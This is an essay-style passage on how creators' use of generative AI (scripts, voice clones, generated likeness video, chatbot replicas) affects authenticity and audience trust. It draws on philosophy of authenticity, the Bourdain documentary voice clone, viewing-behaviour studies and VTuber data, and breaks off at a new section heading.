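# Authenticity and audience trust when creators use generative AI for their voice, likeness and content

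## Creators, audiences and the tools that copy a face or a voice

A creator is a person who publishes to an audience under their own name or a persona and earns from that audience's attention. Creators include YouTubers, podcasters, streamers and the people marketers call influencers. Generative AI, software that produces new text, sound, images or video on request, can now do much of a creator's job. It can write the script, speak it in a copy of the creator's voice, and put the creator's face in a video that nobody filmed. Some creators see this as relief from an exhausting workload, while critics think parts of it break an unspoken agreement with the audience. Much of the dispute is about whether viewers come for the content alone or also for the person behind it, and how they react when they learn or suspect that AI did some of the work.

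### How creators earn

Most creators are very small businesses. According to Public First's *From Living Rooms to Local Economies* (2026), a study that YouTube commissioned, 79% of US creators who earn money from the site make their videos without a team. At the end of 2025, more than 500,000 US channels had over 10,000 subscribers, but only about 11,000 had reached a million.

YouTube sells advertisements on creators' videos and shares 55% of its advertising and subscription revenue with members of its Partner Program. A single view brings in very little. A video that strangers happen to share can pay well for a month, but creators can't rely on that, so they need viewers who come back for the next upload to earn a steady income.

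A company that sponsors a creator pays for the creator's standing with viewers as much as for the airtime, since people who have watched someone for years may take a recommendation much as they would take one from an acquaintance. Sponsors therefore have their own stake in how an audience feels about AI. Mercante (2026), in *The creator economy’s stance on AI is shifting — again*, found some hesitation among brands about AI-generated creator content, and a wish to keep platforms from flagging their posts as AI. YouTube (2026) announced a tool that lets creators replace a sponsored segment once the deal ends and sell the slot again, which is valuable only if people still watch their old videos.

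The remaining money comes directly from viewers, as monthly subscriptions or as tips during a live broadcast. In a 2026 survey of creators by the music-licensing company Epidemic Sound, live streaming ranked as the leading source of revenue at 41%, up from 32% a year earlier, according to the trade outlet Net Influencer. Income from viewers is the most vulnerable to a loss of interest in the creator, because a subscriber can cancel the same day.

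### Parasocial connection

Viewers return to a creator's videos partly because the videos are useful or funny, and partly because they feel they know the person in them. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl named this feeling in a 1956 essay in the journal *Psychiatry*, "Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction". They were writing about radio and television hosts who addressed the microphone or camera as if chatting to a friend. A parasocial connection, in the sense derived from their work, is a one-sided bond in which a viewer feels they know a creator who does not know them. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction*, a university reference page, gives the example of a nightly news anchor's long-time viewer, who talks back to the screen, misses the anchor on days off and trusts the anchor's account of events more than a stranger's. According to the page, Horton and Wohl worked from observation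 and ran no experiments.

Social media makes the relationship between creators and viewers a little less clearly one-sided. Viewers can like and comment, and *How Attitude and Para-Social Interaction Influence Purchase Intentions of Mukbang Users* notes that this can give the impression of a two-way exchange (mukbang is a genre in which people eat large meals on camera). Creators do sometimes reply, but a creator with 100,000 subscribers can know only a small fraction of them.

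Researchers have linked the parasocial bond to most of the behaviour that earns creators money. The mukbang paper cites work in which viewers who had formed this bond with someone were more likely to want to watch that person's videos. *The Impact of Fitness Influencers on a Social Media Platform* cites De Berail, who found that people with a stronger bond to their favourite YouTuber also trusted that YouTuber more, and Lim, who linked the bond to loyalty among viewers of game streamers. *Unveiling the role of virtual streamer’s interaction attributes* reviews earlier work that found similar links with donations and purchases. These are mostly associations, and people may bond with a creator because they already trust them, in which case the bond explains less than it seems to. The studies also did not set out to test whether trust, loyalty and spending would last if viewers learned that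 the creator was partly generated by software.

### A scale of AI use

"Using AI" can range from checking a date to inventing a person. The list below orders the uses that matter for creators roughly by how much of the person they replace, from least to most.

1. Research aid. AI finds, sorts or suggests material, and the creator decides what to say. Gigi Robinson, who hosts the podcast *Creator Etiquette*, told Mercante of using it for analytics, brainstorming, filing and developing concepts.
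2. Editing. The creator films, and AI cuts. Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, describes a YouTube tool that takes instructions in a chat window, then trims the pauses and reorders the clips.
3. Drafted script. AI writes the words and the creator performs them. A history YouTuber might ask for ten minutes on the fall of Constantinople and read the result to the camera with a few changes.
4. Dubbing in the creator's own cloned voice. Think with Google, Google's marketing publication, promotes automatic dubbing that translates a video and adjusts the lips to match. Add a voice clone, and a Spanish cook's viewers in Ohio hear her speak English in what sounds like her own voice.
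5. Generated video of the creator. The creator appears in scenes that never took place before a camera. YouTube's plans for 2026 included tools for making Shorts, its brief vertical videos, with a user's own AI-generated likeness, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube juggles genAI tools and crackdown on AI slop*.
6. Chatbot replica. Software converses with fans as the creator. Deloitte, the consultancy, mentions a streamer who charged fans to talk to an AI clone of herself, and charged more for the real person.
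7. Wholly invented persona, or virtual influencer. There is no real person of that identity behind the face, even if a hired performer supplies some of the movement. Deloitte's example is the synthetic presenters that Chinese shopping services use to review products on livestreams around the clock. A less innocent one is the AI "doctor" giving health advice, a type of channel that YouTube now bars from earning money.

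Research aids, editing tools and drafted scripts count as AI assistance because a real person still presents the result. From dubbing onwards, the audience hears or sees synthetic media, meaning sound, images or video that AI has generated or substantially altered.

The order is open to argument, because the scale tracks how much of the creator's appearance and voice AI has replaced, which is a poor guide to how much of the creator's thinking it has replaced. A drafted script replaces the thinking but leaves the face and voice alone, while a dub copies the voice but keeps all of the creator's ideas. A viewer who follows a science channel for its judgement could reasonably mind the script much more than the dub.

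### How the copies are made

A voice clone is a model that speaks new words in a particular person's voice. Developers first train a general speech model on recordings of thousands of people, until it can turn written text into speech and vary the voice independently of the words. The model represents each voice as a long list of numbers that capture its pitch, timbre, accent and pace. To copy someone, the software works out those numbers from a sample of their speech, then uses them to read any typed sentence in a voice that sounds like theirs. A few seconds of clear audio can produce a recognisable copy. Reproducing the speaker's habits as well, such as where they pause or how they rush a punchline, usually takes further training on half an hour to several hours of their clean speech, without music or other voices. In another version of the technique, a second person performs the lines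 and the software changes only the voice, keeping the performer's timing and emotion.

There are two main ways to generate video of a person. The first starts with real footage of the creator talking to the camera for a few minutes. Software matches the mouth shapes to the sounds, then uses new audio to redraw the mouth and lower face in each frame of the old footage. The same technique matches lips to a dubbed track. The second method generates the whole picture. Developers add random noise to real videos and train a model to recover the originals. The trained model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a written description of the scene and reference pictures of the person. It processes many frames together so that the face stays the same throughout. One good photograph may be enough for a short clip, but a brief recording in which the person speaks and turns their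 head gives a better result, because the model has to infer the profile from a single frontal photo.

An AI replica that chats also needs a language model, the kind that runs ordinary chatbots. Its operator gives the model a description of the creator's character and opinions, along with transcripts of past videos. When a fan asks something, the software looks up relevant passages and the model writes a reply in the creator's manner, which a voice clone can read aloud. A creator can watch a generated video before publishing it and discard it if it is wrong, but nobody can approve thousands of private conversations line by line, so a replica will eventually tell a fan something the creator never said and might not believe.

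Established creators have already published the recordings needed to copy their faces and voices, often hundreds of hours of them. This makes it easy for creators to copy themselves and for other people to copy them, which is why YouTube has been extending a system that searches for unauthorised copies of people's faces.

### How common it is

The most recent figure from a platform comes from a report YouTube published in October 2026. YouTube commissioned the research firm NRG to survey nearly 700 people aged 14 to 44 who had posted a video online in the previous twelve months. The main finding, quoted in *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), was that 61% of respondents in the United States said they were interested in using AI to insert themselves into video content.

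The 61% figure is striking, but it measures interest rather than adoption. The sample included anyone who had posted a video within a year, so a fifteen-year-old with one skateboarding clip counted the same as someone who makes a living from a channel. YouTube also supplies the tools in question, which is another reason for caution. Still, the figure suggests that most young American posters no longer find it outlandish to put their own face through a generator.

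Nearly all the other surveys, which cover actual use, come from companies with something to sell. Adobe's *How creators use AI video tools across platforms* (2026) surveyed 384 people in the US who make videos. It found that 71% had used AI video generation or editing tools, and 41% of that group used them weekly, or about 29% of everyone surveyed. Epidemic Sound put AI use among creators at over 90% in 2026, but a 2024 study by the firm Radius for YouTube had already found 92%, as Net Influencer reported. The same study found that 96% of creators used AI "for creative support", a larger share than used AI tools at all. Presumably the second figure counts only AI users, or people understood the two questions differently. Either way, we learn little from a question to which nearly everyone answers yes.

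Surveys that break AI use down by task are more useful. Editing and idea generation were the most common uses among 1,000 US creators surveyed in January 2026 by The Influencer Marketing Factory, a marketing agency, according to EMARKETER's *Editing and Idea Generation Drive Creators' AI Use* (2026). In the Radius study, 47% used AI for editing text, images, audio or video. The near-universal figures for AI use therefore seem to reflect mostly milder uses. Still, 87% of creators in a November 2025 poll by the agency Billion Dollar Boy, which Mercante cites, had increased their use over the past year. In December 2025, YouTube counted more than a million channels a day using its AI creation tools. That is about twice the number of US channels with over 10,000 subscribers, so many of the channels using the tools must be small or outside the US.

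### Disclosed, undisclosed, suspected and exposed use

How an audience responds to a creator's use of AI depends on what it knows. AI use is disclosed when the creator says that AI took part. It is undisclosed when the creator says nothing and nobody has found out, in which case the audience responds to the work as if a person had made it. Exposure occurs when someone other than the creator discovers undisclosed use, such as a viewer who spots a sixth finger, a former employee, or a platform that adds its own AI label. Suspicion occurs when viewers believe AI was involved, whether or not it was, and a creator who wrote every word has no easy way to prove it.

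Real cases shift from one condition to another. In August 2026 Hank Green, a much-loved science educator on YouTube, used the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in a video about human language. According to *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026), the phrase is common in chatbot replies, and fans suspected that Green was reading an AI-written script. Green denied having a script but admitted to using AI for research. He still faced a backlash, although the use he disclosed was much lower on the scale than the one fans suspected.

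## What "authentic" can mean when a machine has helped

The fans who suspected Hank Green of reading an AI-written script were objecting to the source of his words, not to his face or voice. If someone had instead released a video of a cloned Green reading an essay the real Green had written, they would have objected to the face and voice rather than the words. Yet people would probably have called both videos inauthentic.

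Dutton (2003), in *Authenticity in Art*, recommended first asking, "Authentic as opposed to what?" Dutton's example is a Vermeer forged by Han van Meegeren, which is a fake Vermeer but also an authentic van Meegeren. Dutton sorted most uses of the word in art into two groups, those about where a thing came from and those about whether it truly expresses someone's values and beliefs. Creators' use of AI raises at least three further questions: whether they mean what they say, whether the person whose face or voice appears agreed to it, and whether the events on screen happened.

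### Five senses of the word

A video is authentic in origin if the person it appears to come from made or performed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) calls this the strong sense of the word. It often covers two separate facts, who performed the video and who wrote its words. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the everyday idea of a speaker into an "animator", whose body produces the sound, an "author", who chooses the words, and a "principal", who is committed to what the words say. In casual conversation one person is usually all three. When a minister reads out a speech that an aide wrote, the minister is animator and principal, and the aide is the author. A creator's clip can likewise be authentic in its performance but not its wording, or the reverse.

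The German critic Walter Benjamin gave the best-known account of why origin matters in a 1935 essay on art and mechanical reproduction. For Benjamin, an original painting's authenticity lay in its history of particular places and owners, which no photograph of it shares. He used the word "aura" for what the original loses when copies are everywhere. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) places Benjamin in a line of critics that goes back at least to John Ruskin, who complained in 1853 that industrial manufacture reduced the maker to a tool.

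Benjamin's idea does not carry over neatly to YouTube. A video has no original that viewers can visit, and Benjamin himself thought it senseless to ask which print from a photographic negative was the authentic one. But an ordinary recording keeps something of what he valued, because it comes from a time and place where somebody spoke. A cloned voice reading new words does not, so if Benjamin was right about paintings, it loses something that a century of recording had preserved.

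A work is authentic in expression if it conveys what the person thinks, in that person's manner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, for whom authenticity was the idea that "some things are in some sense really you". Philosophers have long disputed whether there is a true self for a work to match, and some of the critics the encyclopedia cites would drop the ideal altogether. An audience doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it only wants to know whether the work gives the creator's opinion in the way the creator would put it. A teenager in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of how adolescents deal with AI in daily life, asked what AI-generated creative work was for "if you are not expressing yourself".

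Work made with AI can express its creator to a greater or lesser degree, and counting who did which steps is a poor way to measure this. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) argues that authorship depends on whether a person's judgement and reasons keep shaping the work as it develops, including whether they can reject the software's direction and take another. Someone may write dozens of prompts and choose the final version, yet only have selected from the options the software offered. On Cao's test, a creator who knows what they want to say and rejects two AI drafts for missing it has a stronger claim to authorship.

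In three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain, Carson and colleagues found that people felt less authentic about creative work they made with AI than about work they made without it. This difference was linked to a feeling that the AI-assisted work held less of their love, even after the researchers allowed for how much effort the work seemed to have taken and how good it was. The statistical link doesn't prove that the missing love made people feel less authentic. The findings also concern makers' feelings, which viewers can't see.

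Sincerity is narrower. In *Sincerity and Authenticity*, the American literary critic Lionel Trilling (1972) defined it as "a congruence between avowal and actual feeling". By this definition, a creator is sincere if they mean what they say and stand behind it, which makes them the principal in Goffman's scheme whoever wrote the words. A sincere person is true to themselves in order to avoid being false to others, while authenticity, which Trilling thought a more strenuous ideal, means being true to oneself as an end, whatever others think. When viewers praise a YouTuber as "authentic", they often seem to mean something closer to Trilling's sincerity, since they care about whether the YouTuber would mislead them.

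Trilling also noticed that the test of sincerity doesn't suit every kind of work. T. S. Eliot and James Joyce insisted that in their writing they were artists and not persons, so whether they meant what they wrote was irrelevant. A novelist or an actor can still make this argument, but it is much harder for a creator who speaks to the camera in the first person and recommends a product.

Consent is present if the person whose face or voice appears authorised that use of it. Dutton's two groups leave it out, perhaps because until recently a person usually had to take part in a recording for it to exist. The case of Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, shows why consent needs its own category. *AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain’s voice* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) describes her lawsuit alleging that TikTok had taken her voice for its text-to-speech feature without notice or payment. Users could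 type anything for the voice to read, and some typed obscenities. Lawyers for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, answered that nobody would think Standing endorsed every video. If they were right, the feature misled no one about Standing's opinions, but her complaint about permission would be just as strong.

Permission for one use is also not permission for every use. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues for letting creators agree to some uses of their likeness and signature style while refusing others. A podcaster might reasonably license a voice clone to correct a misread date but object to its use in an advertisement.

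Finally, accuracy means that the events in the footage happened roughly as shown. What people say in the footage can still be untrue. If a man films himself explaining that the Earth is flat, the video is accurate in this sense even though his claim is false.

### The cloned voice in *Roadrunner*

Anthony Bourdain was a chef and television traveller whom fans loved because he seemed honest with them. He died by suicide in 2018, and three years later the director Morgan Neville released a documentary about him, *Roadrunner*. In it, Bourdain's voice reads a despairing email he had sent to a friend, the artist David Choe. *The Ethics of a Deepfake Anthony Bourdain Voice* (Rosner, 2021), in the *New Yorker*, described how Neville had paid a software company to build a model of Bourdain's voice to make the recording. The film uses the cloned voice for three lines, forty-five seconds in all. Bourdain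 wrote every word of them but, as far as anyone knows, never said them aloud.

The film did not tell viewers any of this. Neville wanted the clone to blend in with the real recordings so that audiences would never know the difference, according to KQED's *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?* According to the Los Angeles Times, the most important fact about the affair was that almost nobody had noticed. Neville had also considered having the clone narrate the whole film, as Quartz's *The Anthony Bourdain documentary and the ethics of audio deepfakes* reported. When the story broke, many fans called the cloning ghoulish. A critic wrote in The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead* of feeling duped despite having half suspected a reconstruction.

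Rosner was more forgiving than most, arguing that writers lose control of how their words sound once they release them, and that every reading, aloud or silent, is an interpretation. That argument is persuasive for a published book, but Bourdain had sent the email privately to one friend. Tech Policy Press' *Voice clone of Anthony Bourdain prompts synthetic media ethics questions* raised concerns about who could consent to giving a private email a voice when its writer might not have wanted it.

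Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor "to make sure people were cool with that". Ottavia Busia, Bourdain's former wife, replied publicly that she was certainly not the one who had said Bourdain would be cool with it. She later told Rosner that the idea had come up in an early conversation, and that she believed Neville thought he had everyone's blessing. Possibly both were telling the truth as they understood it, and nobody had quite given permission. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, treats permission and honesty as separate issues, and points out that we don't normally object to imitations of people merely because they are dead. Even if Bourdain had left written permission, the audience would still not have known that the voice was AI-generated.

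### Six cases compared

The table sets the Bourdain clone beside five other cases, most of them more ordinary.

| Case | Origin | Expression | Sincerity | Consent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdain's cloned voice in *Roadrunner* | Words yes, performance no | His words, a guessed delivery | Email meant for one friend, not for an audience | Disputed | No, he is not known to have read them aloud |
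| Ghostwritten memoir | Wording no | Depends how far the subject shaped it | Yes, if the subject stands by it | Yes | Depends on the story told |
| Creator dubbed in their own voice | Original yes, translated speech no | Yes, if the translation is good | Yes, but they may be unable to check it | Yes | Scene yes, foreign speech no |
| Person who lost their voice and speaks through a clone | Words yes, sound no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
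| Beauty filter | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Not for the face |
| AI-written apology read aloud by its supposed author | Performance yes, words no | Doubtful | Viewers can't tell | Yes | Yes, the reading happened |

When a person speaks through a voice clone, software produces every sound, but hardly anyone would call the result inauthentic, because the words and meaning are the speaker's own. Many people would find it more fake when a person reads out an AI-written apology, even though the face and voice are real and no synthetic media is involved.

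An apology suffers more than a memoir when somebody else found the words, partly because readers half expect a celebrity's memoir to have a ghostwriter. Finding the words is also part of what an apology offers, since it shows that the person has thought about what they did. Carson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hass and co-authors in which people felt guiltier about having AI write an emotionally meaningful message than about writing it themselves, apparently because passing off the text as their own felt dishonest. A person who asks AI for a draft may still find in it exactly what they had failed to put into words, and mean all of it, but viewers lose a way to tell whether the apology is sincere.

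How well the memoir does on expression depends on how much its subject shaped it. A subject who argued over every chapter easily passes Cao's test, while one who first read the book after it came out does not. Dubbing has a less obvious risk. The Spanish cook authorised the English dub that viewers in Ohio hear, and she means what she said in Spanish, but if she speaks no English, she is vouching for sentences she can't judge.

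The beauty filter fails only on accuracy, and how much this matters depends on the video. On a history channel it matters about as much as the lighting, but it matters more in a review of a skin cream, where viewers look at the reviewer's face to judge whether the cream works.

### If every persona is a performance

All this may seem too scrupulous, given that creators have always relied on pretence. They reshoot laughs that are meant to look spontaneous and tidy only the corner of the bedroom that the camera can see. Bourdain said the process behind his travel programme was "much more manipulative than the fly-on-the-wall approach". In the 1930s, Benjamin complained that film studios built up an artificial "personality" for their stars to make up for the aura that film had taken from the actor. Even off camera, Trilling wrote, "we play the role of being ourselves" because society expects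 us to seem sincere. If the persona was always a product, AI is one more tool for making it, and viewers who feel betrayed misunderstood what they were watching.

The examples are fair, but most of them concern accuracy, and a few concern sincerity. A creator who stages a surprise party for the camera deceives viewers about the surprise, but still turns up and says the lines. The performance is therefore authentic in origin, which a cloned performance can't be. A live performer also reveals more than they planned. Goffman described a BBC documentary about the British royal household in which almost everything seemed guarded, but the Queen slipped for a moment into the unregal position of a storyteller when she talked about her family. Generated video can contain accidents too, but an error such as a sixth finger reveals nothing about the creator.

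Origin can't be the whole answer, because performers were using other people's voices long before AI. Indian film stars mime to songs recorded by playback singers, who are famous in their own right. The pop duo Milli Vanilli also mimed to other people's voices, and lost a Grammy in 1990 when the public found out. The two practices look much alike on screen, but Milli Vanilli's audience, unlike that of Indian films, didn't know someone else was singing.

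Goffman had terms for this in an earlier book, *Frame Analysis*, which Davis and Gamson (1975) reviewed. "Keying" is a set of conventions that leads participants to see an activity as something else, as when actors turn a brawl into a stage fight. "Fabrication" is a deliberate effort to mislead others about what is going on. The reply to the objection, then, is that audiences accept staging when they know its conventions and resent unannounced departures from them.

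Several comparisons people drew with *Roadrunner* fit this well. Jason Sheehan, who had reviewed the film for NPR, wondered whether the clone was so different from the actor Sam Waterston reading historical texts in a Ken Burns documentary. One difference is that nobody mistakes Waterston for the person who wrote them. Karen Hao, then an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, did not object when *The Simpsons* made new lines for a character from recordings of the late actress who had voiced her, since viewers don't think a cartoon character speaks for the actress. Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness pointed Rosner to *Welcome to Chechnya*, whose director replaced the faces of activists in danger but left a slight shimmer around their heads so that viewers would know the faces had been changed.

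A closer comparison is Andrew Rossi's series *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, released a year after *Roadrunner*. It used a voice clone to read Warhol's written words, with his estate's help and a good deal of public explanation. Starling Lab's *After the Rubicon* (2026) credits this openness for the series' very different reception. The openness probably did help, but the two cases also differ in other ways. Warhol had once said that he wanted to be a machine, and audiences had not loved him for being candid with them.

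The reply doesn't fit a later Netflix series, *American Murder: Gabby Petito*, about a young woman killed in 2021 on a road trip she had been documenting online. The makers disclosed that a clone of her voice was reading from her diaries, and her family took part. Starling Lab notes that some viewers were still uncomfortable. They knew they were hearing a clone, so a hidden departure from convention can't explain their reaction. A more likely explanation is that she had written the entries for herself. Her family could authorise the use, but they couldn't know whether she would have agreed to it.

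It also offers little guidance where no convention exists yet. Gregory told Rosner that documentary had no fixed norms for what *Roadrunner* did, and thought that within a couple of years audiences might find it as unremarkable as a narrator reading a letter from the Civil War. YouTube in 2026 is a harder case, because a practice that doesn't bother a viewer who assumes everything is AI can deceive another viewer of the same channel who has never heard of a voice clone.

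Deception can also change conventions. Weavill, in a thesis on professional wrestling, traces how the fixed match began as a fabrication and became open theatre in which the fans play along. The same could happen with voice clones. If enough creators use them without saying so, viewers will eventually stop expecting a real voice, and using a clone will no longer break a convention. The reply explains why an audience feels cheated today, but it gives creators no reason to preserve that expectation.

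## The argument that audiences value the person

If viewers stopped expecting a real voice, a voice clone would deceive nobody. Many critics of AI think the audience would still be worse off, because it came for a person and the person has gone. Their reasoning, the presence argument for short, has four steps:

1. Much of what audiences value is contact with a particular person.
2. That contact requires the person's real attention, effort or presence.
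3. AI that stands in for the person removes it.
4. So the substitution destroys value, even if the content looks and sounds the same.

Suppose a woman gets a funny letter every week from a friend abroad, then learns a year later that the friend had hired an assistant long ago to write them. She enjoyed every letter, but she would probably feel that she had been losing something since the assistant took over, not just since she found out. A creator isn't a friend, but viewers with a parasocial connection might react in much the same way if the creator stopped taking part.

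The letters also show that "destroys value" can mean two things. Viewers might enjoy the work less, or they might enjoy it just as much but get less than they think they are getting. Experiments can measure enjoyment, and nearly all the evidence is about enjoyment. Data on viewing habits won't settle whether an unnoticed loss is still a loss, because that depends on what people have reason to care about.

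### Originals, copies and hours of work

Psychologists have studied the value of a maker's involvement mostly through art. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people value an original artwork more than a perfect duplicate. In one of them, described in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012), 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same scene. The researchers told half of them that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and the other half that one artist had copied the other. The first group gave the paintings similar values, while the second tended to give the original an especially high value and the copy an especially low one.

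In another experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either by hand or with machinery. Working by hand raised the value of the sculpture a good deal, but made far less difference to the furniture. Creators' videos probably vary in the same way. A tutorial on unblocking a sink is closer to the furniture, because any competent person could present it, while a weekly video diary is worth little without the person it is about. The claim that audiences value contact with a particular person is therefore likely to be true of only some channels.

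Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original partly as a unique creative act and partly because the artist physically touched it. A video can be a creative act, but people don't value a digital file for its physical contact with its creator. Newman and Bloom's participants were also responding to imaginary situations. When people judge real works and reproductions, a preference for originals has been hard to find. *How are real artworks and reproductions judged?*, a study from the University of Vienna, tried to explain the absence of this preference by the way people anchor their ratings, but could not.

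Machines also seem to take away effort. In 2004 Kruger and colleagues asked people to judge a poem, telling some that the poet had spent four hours on it and others that it had taken 18. Those who heard 18 liked the poem more and thought it worth more money. The researchers then showed people two paintings and varied which one they said had taken four hours and which 26. People tended to prefer whichever they thought had taken longer, and self-described experts relied on the hours as much as novices did. In a third experiment, people were more impressed by a piece of medieval armour if they thought the smith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, especially when the picture was blurry.

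The finding about the blurry picture is a problem for the presence argument. People relied on effort most when they couldn't see the quality for themselves, which suggests that they used effort as a clue to quality rather than valuing it for its own sake. If so, a viewer who can already tell that a video is good has little reason to care how long it took. The letters are different because the friend's effort in writing them was part of what the reader wanted.

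The effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues that replicated the painting result. The poem result failed to replicate at first, and a second, revised attempt had mixed results. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) found that what people infer from effort depends on whether they are thinking of good art as a product of effort or of talent. The philosopher Emanuele Arielli points out that audiences have often prized work because it looked effortless.

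*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 university students about signs of effort such as process videos, records of the time spent and visible imperfections. These signs also improved the students' opinion of AI-generated work. The sample is small, but the finding fits the idea that effort and human presence appeal to audiences separately. Many fans would feel closer to a creator who spent ten minutes rambling into a phone than to one who spent forty hours directing an AI film in which they never appear.

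### Live and recorded performances

In a test closer to what creators do, Nofar Duani, Alixandra Barasch and Adrian Ward asked whether viewers feel differently about a performance when they know it is live. McCombs School of Business' *Online Viewers Prefer Livestreams to Recordings* describes their five experiments with 3,500 people. In one, people watched a cover band either live or in a recording the next day. In another, the researchers built a streaming site and showed everyone the same videos, changing only whether they appeared to be live.

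Viewers of live video felt 7 percentage points more connected to the performers in one experiment, and enjoyed the performance 5 points more in another. They also chose to watch longer and were more willing to subscribe. The connection was stronger when viewers believed nobody else was watching, and weaker when they could see only a musician's hands.

These gains are modest, and because a human performed in both versions, the experiments don't show how viewers would react to a machine. They do show that people respond to the thought that someone is there at that moment, as well as to the picture and sound. But on the researchers' own site, a video only had to seem live, because the sense of connection came from viewers' belief that it was live, whether or not it was.

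A much larger study of pictures found a similar link between enjoying a work and believing a human made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, and then named a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the gap was about the same whether AI or a human had made it. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI-made favourite. At every level of opinion, at least a third of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made.

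People may enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because it moved them. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Both fit the claim that people want a human behind the work, although any human would do here, because the respondents had no bond with the artists. The result gives less support to the claim that substitution destroys value. People who never suspect AI seem to lose no enjoyment, so a critic who says that hidden AI still cheats them must mean the kind of loss in the letters.

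### What viewers did on a Chinese video platform

All of these experiments relied on ratings, which may not match what people actually watch. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used viewing records from a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They studied the platform's Local Life channel, which is devoted to local businesses. About 30% of the channel's videos came from the platform's own AI tool.

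Researchers paired each viewing of an AI video with a viewing of an ordinary one, matching the pairs on the viewer's age, sex, city and recent habits, the creator's following and past performance, the upload date and the time of day. Across 47,288 pairs, the valid-view rate was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos. A valid view means that someone watched for at least seven seconds, or to the end if the video was shorter. Viewers were also 2.7 points less likely to finish an AI video, although the AI videos averaged 21 seconds against 41 for the ordinary ones, which ought to have made them easier to finish.

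Viewers preferred the ordinary videos, though not by a huge margin. The true preference may be larger, because a detection program flagged 24% of a sample of the supposedly human videos as AI-generated. If the program was right, some AI videos were counted as human.

The creators who used AI made up for the weaker response by posting more. Shi and colleagues matched 2,497 creators who had adopted the tool with similar creators who had not, and over two months the two groups got about the same total views. A substantial part of the adopters' views still came from their human-made videos, so their AI videos alone did not match the non-adopters' total. Posting more also has limits, because the platform's recommendation system showed AI videos to fewer people than comparable human-made ones, and showed new AI videos less as the number of AI videos grew.

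This result is an argument for using AI if a creator thinks only about next month's views. Its meaning for creators with a following is less clear, because the matched creators averaged about 15 followers, so almost nobody in the study could have missed a person they felt they knew. The viewing records also don't measure parasocial connection, which Carney, Riveros and Tully have studied directly.

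We also can't tell from the data why viewers left. They may have missed a human presence, or the AI videos may have been worse. Matching made the viewers and creators comparable, but not the quality of the videos, and an ordinary video about a noodle shop may not show a person at all. To isolate the effect of a person's absence, researchers would need videos of equal quality that differed only in whether someone had taken part.

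### Performers behind cartoon faces

Some very successful creators never show their face, which looks like a problem for the presence argument. VTubers, short for virtual YouTubers, appear as animated characters while a human performer supplies the voice and movements in real time. The VTuber Ironmouse was the first female streamer to pass 100,000 paying subscribers on the live-streaming site Twitch, according to The Information. *Understanding the Consequences of VTuber Reincarnation* (Wei, 2026) notes that VTubers also make up 31 of the 50 highest earners of all time from Super Chats, the paid messages viewers send during YouTube broadcasts.

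Only a VTuber's face is artificial. The performer talks, reacts and reads out viewers' messages, and fans seem well aware of this. Yin and Shen (2025) interviewed 21 viewers for *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual*. The viewers found intimacy and authenticity in the performer, and escapism and novelty in the character. VTubers are therefore evidence that audiences can have contact with a person without seeing the person's likeness.

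They also offer a rare chance to see what happens when a person and a character separate. An agency usually owns the character and retires it when the performer leaves. The performer often returns under a new name and face, which fans call reincarnation. Wei studied 12 such cases, comparing roughly the last month of the old character with the first month of the new one. On average, the new character had 43% fewer viewers and 76% fewer paying supporters.

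Fans appear to be attached to the combination of performer and character. More of them should have followed the performer if they had cared only about the person. Agencies could have hired a new performer and carried on if fans had cared only about the character, but Wei cites research in which characters declined after a change of performer. About 65% of the paying supporters who didn't follow the performer didn't move to any other VTuber either, which suggests that they were attached to someone in particular.

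The 76% figure probably overstates how much the character matters. Contracts often prevent performers from announcing who they used to be, so some fans may never have found their new channels. Fans may also make more payments than usual during a farewell month, and any new channel has to build an audience. Still, *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* (2025) found that fans grieved for retired characters even when they knew where the performer was now streaming. Among other things, they missed the character's friendships with the agency's other VTubers, which the performer couldn't take along.

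A creator who hands a channel over to an AI replica keeps the name, the face and the history but removes the person, which is the opposite of reincarnation. The nearest thing to a precedent is Kizuna AI, a pioneering VTuber who, despite the name, had a human voice actress. In 2019 her makers introduced several versions of the character with different actresses, and fans suspected that they were phasing out the original one. Morrissy (2019) reported in *Chinese Kizuna Ai Fans Revolt* that the character's channel on the Chinese site Bilibili lost almost 100,000 subscribers in a week. The face was the same, so fans may have left because they wanted the original actress, but the phasing out was only a rumour, and many fans also objected to two new videos that showed the character with a sexual expression they found disrespectful. Kizuna AI later denied that her voice had ever changed, insisting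 "There's no one behind me!" (Morrissy, 2021, *Kizuna Ai Insists Her Voice Actor Was Never Changed in Recent Video*), but she said this in character, so it does little to settle whether the actress was being replaced.

### A streamer with nobody inside

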